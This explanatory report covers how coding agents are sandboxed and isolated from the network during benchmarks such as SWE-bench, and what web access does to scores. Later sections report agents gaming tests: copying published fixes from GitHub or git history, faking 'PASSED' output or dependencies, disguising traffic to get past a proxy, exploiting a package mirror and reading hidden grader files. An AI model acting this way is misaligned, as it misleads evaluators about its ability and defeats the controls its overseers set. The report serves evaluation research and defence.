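# Testing coding agents in sandboxes and using them on the open internet

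## Coding agents, sandboxes and network access

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. A user gives it a task in plain words, such as a bug report, and it reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps before reporting back. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Companies and researchers often test coding agents in closed environments with no internet access. Developers then connect the same agents to the web, live accounts and production systems, which serve real customers.

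### The agent loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so a separate program, the harness, opens files and starts programs for it. Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes its loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

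Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent typically handles the request "fix the failing tests". It runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. No one scripts the order of these steps. The model produces each command from text that includes the results of earlier ones, so a missing package or a web page that happens to load can lead the same model to take different steps.

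A trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Claude Code saves each session's trajectory as a plain text file on the user's machine. The model may work from less than the full record because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost.

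### Sandboxes and the network

A harness will run whatever command the model writes unless something stops it, so people run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes free software for building sandboxes. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and which outside systems the model can contact. These vary independently, so a sandbox can protect its host computer well and still allow full internet access.

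The usual sandbox for coding tests is a container, a package of files and programs that runs much like a separate machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own kernel and is therefore more strongly isolated. Containers suit testing because a researcher can build one with the right version of every dependency, start a fresh copy for each run and delete it afterwards.

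Network access is a separate setting. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes its setup in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. By default, a sandbox on its test platform can reach only the other containers in the same test and a local name server. If a task needs Python packages, a researcher can add the package index and its file host to an allowlist, a list of the only network destinations the sandbox permits. The agent's commands can reach the public internet in an open run but not in a sealed one. An allowlist gives a level of access between the two, depending on what is on it.

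### Two channels

In a run with "no internet access", the harness usually still connects to the model over a network, because the large commercial models run on their providers' servers. Codex, for example, sends each prompt as a web request. A sealed run keeps this connection but blocks the agent's own commands from reaching the internet. If the model requests a command that downloads a web page, the harness receives this as normal and runs the command inside the sandbox, where the download fails. The harness then returns the error message to the model like any other output.

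On METR's platform, a trusted process outside the sandbox makes every call to the model. The sandbox holds neither the model service's address nor a key for it. UK AISI's testing framework, Inspect, has the same design, running outside the sandbox and sending commands into it. UK AISI acknowledges one weak point in this separation. Output has to return from the sandbox to the harness, and a future agent might use that path to attack the harness's code.

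A sandbox does not keep a user's code from the model provider. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* says that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider "with or without a sandbox". A sandbox also may not cover every tool. In Codex, according to Bolin, it applies only to the built-in tool for running shell commands. Tools that users add through MCP servers, which are programs that link an agent to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. His example configuration also includes a web search tool supplied by OpenAI's service. That tool does not depend on the sandbox's network, so it could bring web content into a run whose commands had no network access. Checking whether a test was closed therefore means looking at the tool list as well as the network settings.

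### How SWE-bench turns a fixed bug into a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare models. SWE-bench, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A user who finds a bug reports it by opening an issue, and a programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code.

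To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix, and kept it only if it installed cleanly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions that the fix itself had introduced, since nobody could guess the names. The final set has 2,294 tasks.

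The next step is to split each pull request in two. Changes to test files become the hidden tests, and everything else becomes the reference solution. The model receives only the code as it stood before the fix and the text of the issue. Comments on the issue are included only up to the date of the programmer's first commit, because later ones might reveal the solution. To grade an answer, the benchmark's software applies the model's changes to the code and runs the tests. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass. These include the tests that failed because of the bug and others that check whether older functions still work, of which the median task has 51. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

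An average task has an issue of 195 words and a codebase of 438,000 lines, while the reference solution changes about 33 lines in one or two files. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right place to edit. The first models tested received a selection of files and wrote a single answer instead of working as agents, and the best of them resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, explains that in the agent version the model edits the code directly inside a sandbox, and that each task has its own container image with the repository as it was just before the fix.

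Many results refer to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) explains that human software engineers read the tasks and removed those with vague issues or overly strict tests. Newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys, contain longer and harder problems.

The tests check only the finished code, so the score doesn't show what else the agent did along the way. Because every task comes from a public pull request, the programmer's solution is normally on the open web, where an agent with internet access could look it up.

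### One bug in three settings

Suppose a user reports that the date parser in an open-source Python library rejects 29 February, and the fix is a few lines long. The table compares an agent working on this fix in a sealed test, in a vendor-run cloud container, and on a developer's laptop.

| | Sealed test | Vendor's cloud container | Developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | The issue and the code before the fix | The user's repository and whatever the user has set up around it | The project, plus whatever the developer's own commands can open |
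| Can change | Files in a disposable container | Files in a temporary container | Project files, other local files, remote systems |
| Can contact | Nothing outside the test | Nothing while the model is in control, unless the user opens the network | Anything the developer's machine and logins can reach, within any sandbox |
| Who is watching | Nobody live; researchers can read the trajectory later | The user, afterwards; the vendor's abuse monitors | The developer or a classifier, action by action, or nobody |
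| What a mistake can damage | The score | The user's code, if a bad change gets through review | Local data, shared code, databases, live services |

An agent that deleted the whole library in the sealed test would fail only that one task, because the next run starts from a clean copy. The researchers have to protect the test itself, and METR advises putting hidden tests or reference solutions in a separate container with no network connection so that the agent cannot fetch them.

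The cloud container looks similar from the inside, but the code belongs to someone who wants to use the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how Codex worked at launch. During a setup phase, the container is online while it copies the repository and installs its dependencies. It then goes offline, and the model takes control for the agent phase. At the end, the user sees a log of the agent's actions and a diff, a line-by-line view of the changes, and decides whether to turn the changes into a pull request.

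OpenAI also listed the accidents this design was meant to prevent. An agent with network access could mistakenly send enough requests to resemble a denial-of-service attack, or destroy data in a remote database. It might also encounter a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider has put in a web page, file or tool result to make the agent follow their instructions. With the network off, the main remaining risk is buggy or insecure code that the user fails to notice. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud containers have network access off by default during the agent phase, but users can turn it on. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a similar choice for Claude Code.

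On the laptop, the boundary depends much more on the developer's settings. Claude Code can use any command that the developer could run, including package managers and git, the program that tracks versions of code and sends them to shared servers. If the date library's tests write to a shared database, running them changes that database. Codex is more restricted by default on a user's machine, where OpenAI keeps the network off for its commands and the agent has to ask before running one that needs it.

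Such a request is a permission prompt, in which the harness pauses and asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the permission mode determines whether Claude Code asks before an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. In Manual mode, the developer approves most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it rates as risky. In bypass mode, the agent acts without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, which changed who reviews the agent's actions even for people who never touched the settings.

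Recovery is harder on the laptop too. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit to the date parser, but it has no such copy of a remote database or a deployed service. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes cases in which agents deleted git branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a remote server.

The agent might write the same few lines in all three places and get the same benchmark score each time, but the consequences of everything else it did would differ greatly. How much can we learn from a sealed run about the same agent in use, when its commands can reach the internet and other people's systems? And when many people have used an agent that way, how much can we learn about the risk from the record of their use? That record comes from sessions with different sandboxes and degrees of supervision,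 and much of the public information about it comes from the companies that sell the agents.

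## How a test environment is closed off, and why

Most coding projects need packages from the internet before their tests will run, so researchers usually download everything first and cut the connection just before the agent starts. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), of the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, describe the full procedure in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their benchmark is a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks.

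### From image to grade

The first step is to build an image, the saved template from which every run gets a fresh container. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, built a test set of 112 old security bugs and assembled each image in three layers. The bottom layer has the compilers and tools for one programming language. The middle layer adds the project's code as it stood before the fix and its dependencies, and the top layer adds the agent's own program. Building the images for Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, the version of that benchmark for UK AISI's Inspect, can take up to several hours and about 280 GB of disk space, according to its instructions.

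Before freezing the image, researchers have to remove the answer from it, because the repository's history may include the later commit that fixed the bug. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch deletes all history after the date of the issue. Le and colleagues replace the entire history with a single commit, because earlier commits can also reveal the fix. In one trial with the history left in, an agent was repairing a Go library that cleans up HTML. It looked up how the maintainers had fixed an earlier bug mentioned in the issue and found the same change that the new bug needed.

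The harness then restricts network access. Harbor's *Network Policy* page describes three modes (public, allowlist and no network), which a task's author can set separately for the environment, the agent's run and the grading. Dan and colleagues, who use Harbor, leave the network open during setup, allow only the model provider's address while the agent works, and open the network again for grading. Claude Code and Codex need that connection because they are harnesses that run inside the sandbox in this setup, and they would stop working if they couldn't reach their models. METR's platform and Inspect don't need it because their harnesses run outside the sandbox. Dan and colleagues also switched off the web tools that Claude Code and Codex run outside the sandbox.

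The agent has 50 minutes. When it finishes or runs out of time, the harness saves a diff of the agent's changes, applies it to a fresh container from the same image and runs the hidden tests there.

The original version of the benchmark graded each answer in the container the agent had just used, with everything else the agent had changed still in place. To show this weakness, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that left the source code alone but replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", and it got full marks. Some real agents did something similar when the closed network kept them from downloading a dependency. They built a fake one outside the project's files. Google's Gemini did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and an open model called Inkling also did it. These runs passed in the used container and failed in a fresh one.

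A fresh container still has to run the agent's code, and that code can print a false result. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares how common frameworks handle this problem. The standard SWE-bench software uses a fresh container but reads the test result from a log that the submitted code can influence. Inspect keeps its scoring program outside the sandbox, but the scorer typically runs the tests in the container where the agent worked. Houlamy and colleagues propose moving the expected answers into a separate program that receives only the tested code's outputs and checks them. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design.

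### Four strengths of closure

Instructing an agent is the weakest way to limit its internet use. In version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the maintainers leave the internet open but tell agents not to look for solutions or hints to the specific task. They report that this works surprisingly well. The agent's commands can still reach the whole internet, so someone has to check whether it complied. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* for version 2.0, a run that finds its solution online scores zero, and submitters must supply the trajectory of every passing run. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics simulation code, a second model reads each run's logs and code for signs of network use, and any violation counts as a failure.

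A written rule can also forbid too much. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, originally told agents in one security benchmark not to look up any further details of a vulnerability. CAISI explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it changed the rule because human researchers routinely download the source code of the program they are studying. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up published analyses and attack code.

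A second approach is to remove web search and page-fetching from the tools that the harness offers the model. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) did this for its benchmark runs. But Le and colleagues point out that an agent with a shell can still download files with curl or use git to fetch the project's latest code. Removing the shell as well would prevent this, but the agent would then have little in common with the products people use. In PatchAgent, a system for repairing security bugs, the model has only three special-purpose tools and can't run commands of its own choosing.

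An allowlist restricts the sandbox's traffic instead of the model's tools. The sandbox sends its requests to a proxy, a program that forwards requests to permitted sites and refuses the rest. On Hawk, METR's test platform, the proxy normally accepts requests that fetch something from a listed site and refuses uploads. An agent can therefore copy a repository from GitHub, if GitHub is on the list, but can't push changes to it. METR cautions that the web address in a request can carry data out, and that the proxy doesn't control what a site does with the requests it receives.

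A permitted site may also hold the answer. If the Python package index is permitted and the task is the date-parser bug, the agent could install a later release of the library that already contains the fix. Houlamy and colleagues list this among the tricks that evaluators have already seen. A blocklist, which names forbidden sites and permits all others, leaves even more open, because the researcher has to think of every site that might hold a copy of the fix.

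The shortest useful allowlist contains only the services that the agent's own program needs. The tests in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used such a list, with web search switched off. The researchers noted that an agent might still turn search back on by editing its own configuration. Agents do try to get around such restrictions. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model provider, and the proxy refused it.

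The strictest option is to block all of the agent's traffic using controls the agent can't change. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild an application from its running interface, blocks traffic differently on each operating system. On Ubuntu, a filter applies to the agent's user account. On macOS and Windows, the firewall denies connections for the whole machine by default. The web tasks run in a network space with no route out except narrow relays to the model and to the application the agent has to copy. If a check finds the isolation broken, the researchers discard the run instead of lowering the model's score.

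Even when the internet is completely blocked, the agent can use anything in the image and anything the model remembers from training. An early version of Le and colleagues' harness gave the agent administrator rights, and in a rerun of that set-up the agent found the official fix in a folder intended for the grader. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes in their benchmark are older than the models they tested. Those models may therefore have seen the fixes in training.

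### Who closes the network and who leaves it open

UK AISI's published default, like METR's, is no internet access. In Inspect Evals' version of SWE-bench, access stays off unless the researcher changes "allow_internet" from false to true. Hawk has a standard level and a strict level, which differ in who can make exceptions. At the standard level, a task's author can open the network for it. At the strict level, only whoever launches the test can do so, and Hawk rejects any task set up to use the internet if that person hasn't named any permitted hosts.

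| Test | What the agent's commands can reach online |
|---|---|
| Inspect Evals, SWE-bench | Nothing, by default |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Nothing |
| CAISI, coding tests | Nothing |
| METR, Hawk at the standard level | Nothing, unless the task's author opens it |
| METR, Hawk at the strict level | Hosts named by the person launching the test |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | The model provider |
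| CAISI, security tests | Package sources and a list of approved sites |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Everything, with a rule against looking up solutions |

Many benchmarks have no such policy. In October 2026, Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for testing how well models repair security bugs, and found none that enforces isolation at the network level. The question of internet access applies to only five of them, because the other eight have no agent set-up. SWE-bench and its multilingual successor leave network access to the harness. SEC-bench uses Docker's default networking, which permits outgoing connections. PatchAgent and a system called Agentless keep the model offline by limiting what it can do, without blocking the network itself.

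The survey also covers benchmarks as published, and the people who run them may set stricter rules. Epoch AI and Inspect Evals both block network access for SWE-bench, although the benchmark doesn't require it. Readers therefore can't tell from a SWE-bench score alone whether the agent was online.

### Keeping runs repeatable

The most common reason to close the network is to keep the agent from finding answers online. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of 642 runs with Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code. Two other reasons apply even to a private task whose answer is nowhere online.

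One reason to close off a test environment is that the internet changes. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes an early task that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Two agents tested on this task a month apart could have faced quite different problems.

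Freezing the image doesn't keep a test from changing if the network stays open. Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed the exact image for each of its 89 tasks, yet Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that nine tasks relied on something outside the image that had since changed. Version 2.1 repaired 28 tasks, some for this reason and others for unclear instructions or too little computing power. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Changes in outside services can account for only part of that rise. Still, faults of this sort seem to distort estimates of an agent's ability more than comparisons between agents.

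Sealing a run doesn't keep everything constant. Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading because 32 of their tasks download dependencies while the tests run, so grades for those tasks could change over time. Frozen images also become outdated. Some of theirs lacked system software that newer harnesses needed, and the researchers had to patch them before the harnesses would install.

Agents also add variation to the results. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks, with the same closed network. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success and failure, the choice of model less than 3%, and the choice of harness 0.3%. Most of the remaining variance was specific to individual runs on individual tasks. Each combination of model and harness had only one counted attempt at each task, so this variance includes both chance and differences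 in how well models suit particular tasks. A sealed environment gives every agent the same conditions, but researchers still need repeated runs to measure how much an agent's results vary.

### Protecting outsiders

The other reason is containment, because an agent with an open connection can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. The danger is greatest in tests of hacking ability, where the task is to break into something. METR requires these tests to be isolated from the public internet and the surrounding infrastructure unless the agreed scope of the test includes them.

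Containment needs a firmer barrier than fair scoring does. A researcher who finds in the trajectory that the agent copied a solution can set the score to zero, but nobody can undo an attack on an outside server that way. A rule in the prompt with an audit afterwards may therefore be good enough for a leaderboard, but it is a poor way to protect third parties. The direction of traffic also matters, since Hawk's limit on uploads makes it harder for an agent to do damage elsewhere while doing little to stop it from reading a published fix on a permitted site.

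Hawk also blocks the sandbox from reaching METR's private cloud network, the cloud services that hand out credentials, and the containers of other runs, whatever a task's settings allow. According to METR, Hawk doesn't attempt a trial escape before a sensitive test, so researchers have to read through the final network settings themselves. METR also notes that many containers share the host's kernel unless someone requests stronger isolation, and that the network rules can't restrict what an agent does at a permitted destination. For that, it suggests having a person approve actions live.

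The destinations an agent is allowed to reach can be a weak point. Houlamy and colleagues report that in an OpenAI test in July 2026, agents got around the network controls by exploiting flaws in a package mirror (a local copy of a package index) that they were allowed to use.

### What closure costs

Some tasks don't work offline. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and leaves out 16 that are unreliable on its systems, typically because their tests need a network or because package versions conflict. The effect on scores is probably small. Epoch calculates that the omission would change GPT-5 Mini's result on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that it could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic later repaired the missing ones and ran all 500.

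Telling the agent about a restriction can be enough to fix the problems it causes. Dan and colleagues added a fact about the environment, such as the absence of a network or the exact version of a dependency, to five instructions. Other problems are harder to fix. Some SWE-bench issues contain links or images that an offline agent can't open, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* accepts this limitation to prevent leaks.

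Agents also have legitimate uses for the internet. In CAISI's tests, they mostly used it to install packages. On security tasks, they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers to solve codebreaking puzzles, so CAISI keeps part of the network open for those tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers argue more broadly that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out the most an agent can do, but allowing every tool makes it harder to tell how much of a success came from the agent's own work.

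A restricted network can also break the harness in ways that make the model look weak. Le and colleagues noticed that some Claude Code runs took tens of minutes longer than the work seemed to need. They found that Claude Code was sending every shell command to a second, smaller model for a safety check, and that their proxy had no route to that model. Each check hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. Large projects were delayed most because they need the most commands. Nothing in the agent's trajectory showed the cause, so a researcher could easily have blamed the model for running out of time.

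Finally, scores obtained under different network policies aren't comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't give a clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading trajectories the others had posted. No standard correction exists, because the effect depends on how often each model goes online and what it does there. Under the numbering rule Terminal-Bench adopted with version 4.0, any change to the agent's environment requires running the agents again, while a change to the grading requires only regrading old runs. Le and colleagues recommend that every published result list the agent's tools and network access. Even then, comparing two versions of a benchmark may not isolate the effect of the network. Dan and colleagues changed the task wording, grading and network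 access of SWE-bench Pro together, so the difference between old and new scores reflects all three.

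## What internet access does to benchmark scores

Answer lookup means finding a benchmark task's published solution during the run instead of working it out. It is possible on benchmarks such as SWE-bench because their tasks are old bugs that someone has already fixed in public. In the date-parser example, the maintainers' fix for 29 February may have been on GitHub for years by the time an agent gets the task. An agent that finds the fix can copy it and pass every hidden test without working out what was wrong with the parser.

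### Where agents find the fix

The simplest place for an agent to look for a fix is the project's own GitHub page. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-agent company Cursor, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix a bug in the Druid database. The agent used GitHub's public interface to find which files the merged pull request had changed, then reproduced the fix.

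The repository's history can also contain the fix. Git saves each version as a commit, and a branch is a name that points to one. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that resetting a repository to an earlier commit moves that pointer but leaves the later commits in storage until git's clean-up deletes them. Someone who builds a test by copying a project and resetting it to the day before the fix may therefore include the fix along with the bug. In one of Jain's examples, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 found the commit that fixed the bug it was given, displayed it, and applied it with a single git command.

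Other clues can also prompt an agent to search for an existing solution. In one task, based on a 2019 issue in the data-processing tool jq, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the copy of jq installed in the container was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page that mirrored SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the reference solution. A third obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they expected into its code.

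### Cursor's audit

To measure how common this is, Cursor built an AI agent to audit 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditor read each task and everything the agent had done, but didn't see whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Across all 731 runs, including the failures, 57% found the fix on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word, and 9% took it from the repository's history.

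Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that replaced the repository's history with a single commit until grading and blocked all network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point.

Jain also reports results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The words in brackets are effort settings.

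| Model | Standard harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

Sealing the runs changes the ranking as well as the scores. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting in the full results, Composer 2.5 falls from ninth in the standard harness to last in the strict one, while Opus 4.6 at Max rises from fifteenth to eighth. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 also shrinks, from almost 15 points with the standard harness to 6 with the strict one, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on access to the web and the history.

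The three Claude versions in the table lose more points with each release, and Jain concludes that newer models do this far more. The GPT models in the same study don't show that increase. The loss doesn't rise steadily with effort either, since Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at its lowest setting, 3.8 at "high" and 9.1 at Max.

Cursor has an interest in the outcome because it sells Composer and the study recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. The results help the case for CursorBench but are unflattering to Composer, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor says it doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for its model.

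### How many points lookup adds

Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks it had looked up. If 63% of its passes were copies, as the audit found, copying accounts for about 55 of its 87.1 points and everything else for about 32. If it had been unable to solve any of the copied tasks itself, its strict score in the rerun would have been near 32%, but it was 73.0%. Sealing removed 14 points, or about a quarter of the 55.

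A separate group got a similar result on the same benchmark. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds. The other 114 would account for nearly 16 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks.

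The share of passes that were copied is easy to confuse with the drop in score. The share describes how the agent gets its passes when a solution is within reach, while the drop measures how much the benchmark overstates what the agent can do without one. A headline that 63% of successes were lookups makes the score sound far more inflated than it was, but a modest drop in score can hide that an agent copies most of the time.

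The strict score may understate or overstate the agent's ability. The strict harness blocked documentation and discussion forums along with the fixes, so some of the lost 14 points may come from tasks where the agent had a legitimate need for the web. But the agent could still get a fix from its training or from a newer release in the package registries, which stayed open, so "solvable without lookup" doesn't always mean that the agent worked out the answer.

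The 14 points are also a net difference between two separate sets of runs, and some tasks could go from fail to pass by luck. This effect may be small. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

I would put less weight on the exact 63%. 

The auditor was a model, and Jain gives no error rate for it. It might, for instance, count a run as retrieved when the agent had already found the bug and opened the official fix only to check its work. The agent also attempted retrieval more often when Cursor's prompt told it to work without stopping.

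### Web access and repository history

Cursor closed both routes at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the future git history from the SWE-bench Pro containers. Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32.

The result for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with Cursor's. Removing the history alone lowered its score by almost 7 points in one study, while removing the history and most of the web lowered it by less than one point in the other. The prompts may explain the difference. When the researchers added an instruction to "inspect git history", the leaked commits raised the scores of two open models, Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3-Coder Next, by 17.13% and 21.12% over their results in cleaned containers. One line in a prompt can thus have a larger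 effect than the difference between the two studies, so a drop measured in one harness is weak evidence about the same model in another.

Agents still look for the official fix when every known way to reach it is blocked. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with the network blocked and all later commits deleted. Each model had three runs per task and could read the code but not change it. Nearly every model searched for the fix. They typically began with honest work and turned to the git history when they got stuck. Some then searched git's raw storage for commits that no branch pointed to, and some searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Attempts were rare on the easier tasks.

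Some of what Gui counts as searching for answers may be ordinary work. His most severe category includes listing installed packages and system libraries, which programmers often do when a build fails. His list of suspicious commands also includes pacman queries, though one of the 20 tasks concerns a package for pacman, Arch Linux's package manager. The attempts to recover deleted commits are harder to explain as ordinary work.

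Gui argues that models learned this habit in training. Developers train coding models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a task's tests pass. They build many of these tasks from public repositories, as SWE-bench does. If the training containers exposed the fixes, copying a fix would have earned the same reward as solving the task. This would explain why agents search even when no fix is available, but Gui observed finished models and didn't test how training shaped them.

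### Other tests with the network open

Agents also look up answers to documentation tasks. In DoGBench, they update a project's user documentation after a change to its code. Liu, Silva and colleagues (*DOGBENCH*, 2026) audited an earlier version of the benchmark and found that agents had retrieved the pull request the task came from in 31% of runs, even though the researchers had masked the projects' identities to prevent this. In another 6%, agents copied from the trajectories of other agents running on the same host. The current version blocks network access to everything except the model providers and gives each run a fresh container, and the researchers found no confirmed case of copying in it. They don't report how much the lookups had raised scores.

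*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Agents write gameplay rules for projects in Godot, a free game engine, and 23 of the 72 tasks use large existing projects, most of them public. The researchers ran five combinations of model and harness on those 23 tasks twice, once with the network open and once with it sealed. Four of the five retrieved the original project's source code in the open runs, and all four scored higher in those runs than in the sealed ones. The researchers read through trajectories and found agents reusing the retrieved code directly.

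The direct reuse is stronger evidence than the scores. There are only 23 tasks, so each is worth more than 4 points, and when Che and colleagues repeated sealed runs of the full benchmark, a configuration's score typically varied by the equivalent of two or three tasks. The prompts also differed. Only the sealed prompt told agents that they had no internet access and should work from the files provided, which could have narrowed the gap between open and sealed runs by saving agents time on failed downloads.

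### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Early estimates of how often agents looked up answers were low. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search of the agency's old test logs. A model-based tool searched the logs, and people checked the successful cases it found. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had passed by reading newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string called a flag, they had found flags or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of logs. CAISI presented both figures as lower bounds.

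These percentages come from a few cases. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two lookups that led to a pass, both by OpenAI's o3, which attempted 498 tasks. In one, o3 wrote that it would download the fix from GitHub for "a lesson". On Cybench, GPT-5 had three such successes and o3 had one. The counts exclude failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found were much more common.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Cybench from the security company dreadnode, found far more cheating. The researchers tested 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's puzzles. They gave the agents web search and, in the first condition, no rule against using it to find solutions. Of 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, which the researchers defined as searching for published solutions or reading flags and grading files from the test system.

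The later study's 37.1% is a share of passing runs only, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs. The 78 cases are about 15% of all 506 runs in that condition, still around 50 times CAISI's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their broader definition and the absence of any rule. Their agents also had purpose-built search tools, while CAISI's went online through the command line and Python.

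The same study then added a rule to the prompt against searching for solutions or reading the flag directly, and the results resemble Cursor's. Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without the rule, 11 of them by cheating, and 20 with it, none by cheating. Across the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, total passes barely changed, from 205 to 204, while passes by cheating fell from 75 to 30. The models could evidently solve many of the puzzles they had been looking up. Each model had one run per puzzle in each condition, so any single model's result could be partly due to chance.

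The share of runs with any attempt to cheat was 33.0% with no rule, 18.6% with the milder prompt, and 8.5% with a sterner prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Under the sterner prompt, the remaining attempts shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on two puzzles under the milder prompt and passed neither. Under the sterner one, it never tried to cheat, but it passed only 14 puzzles.

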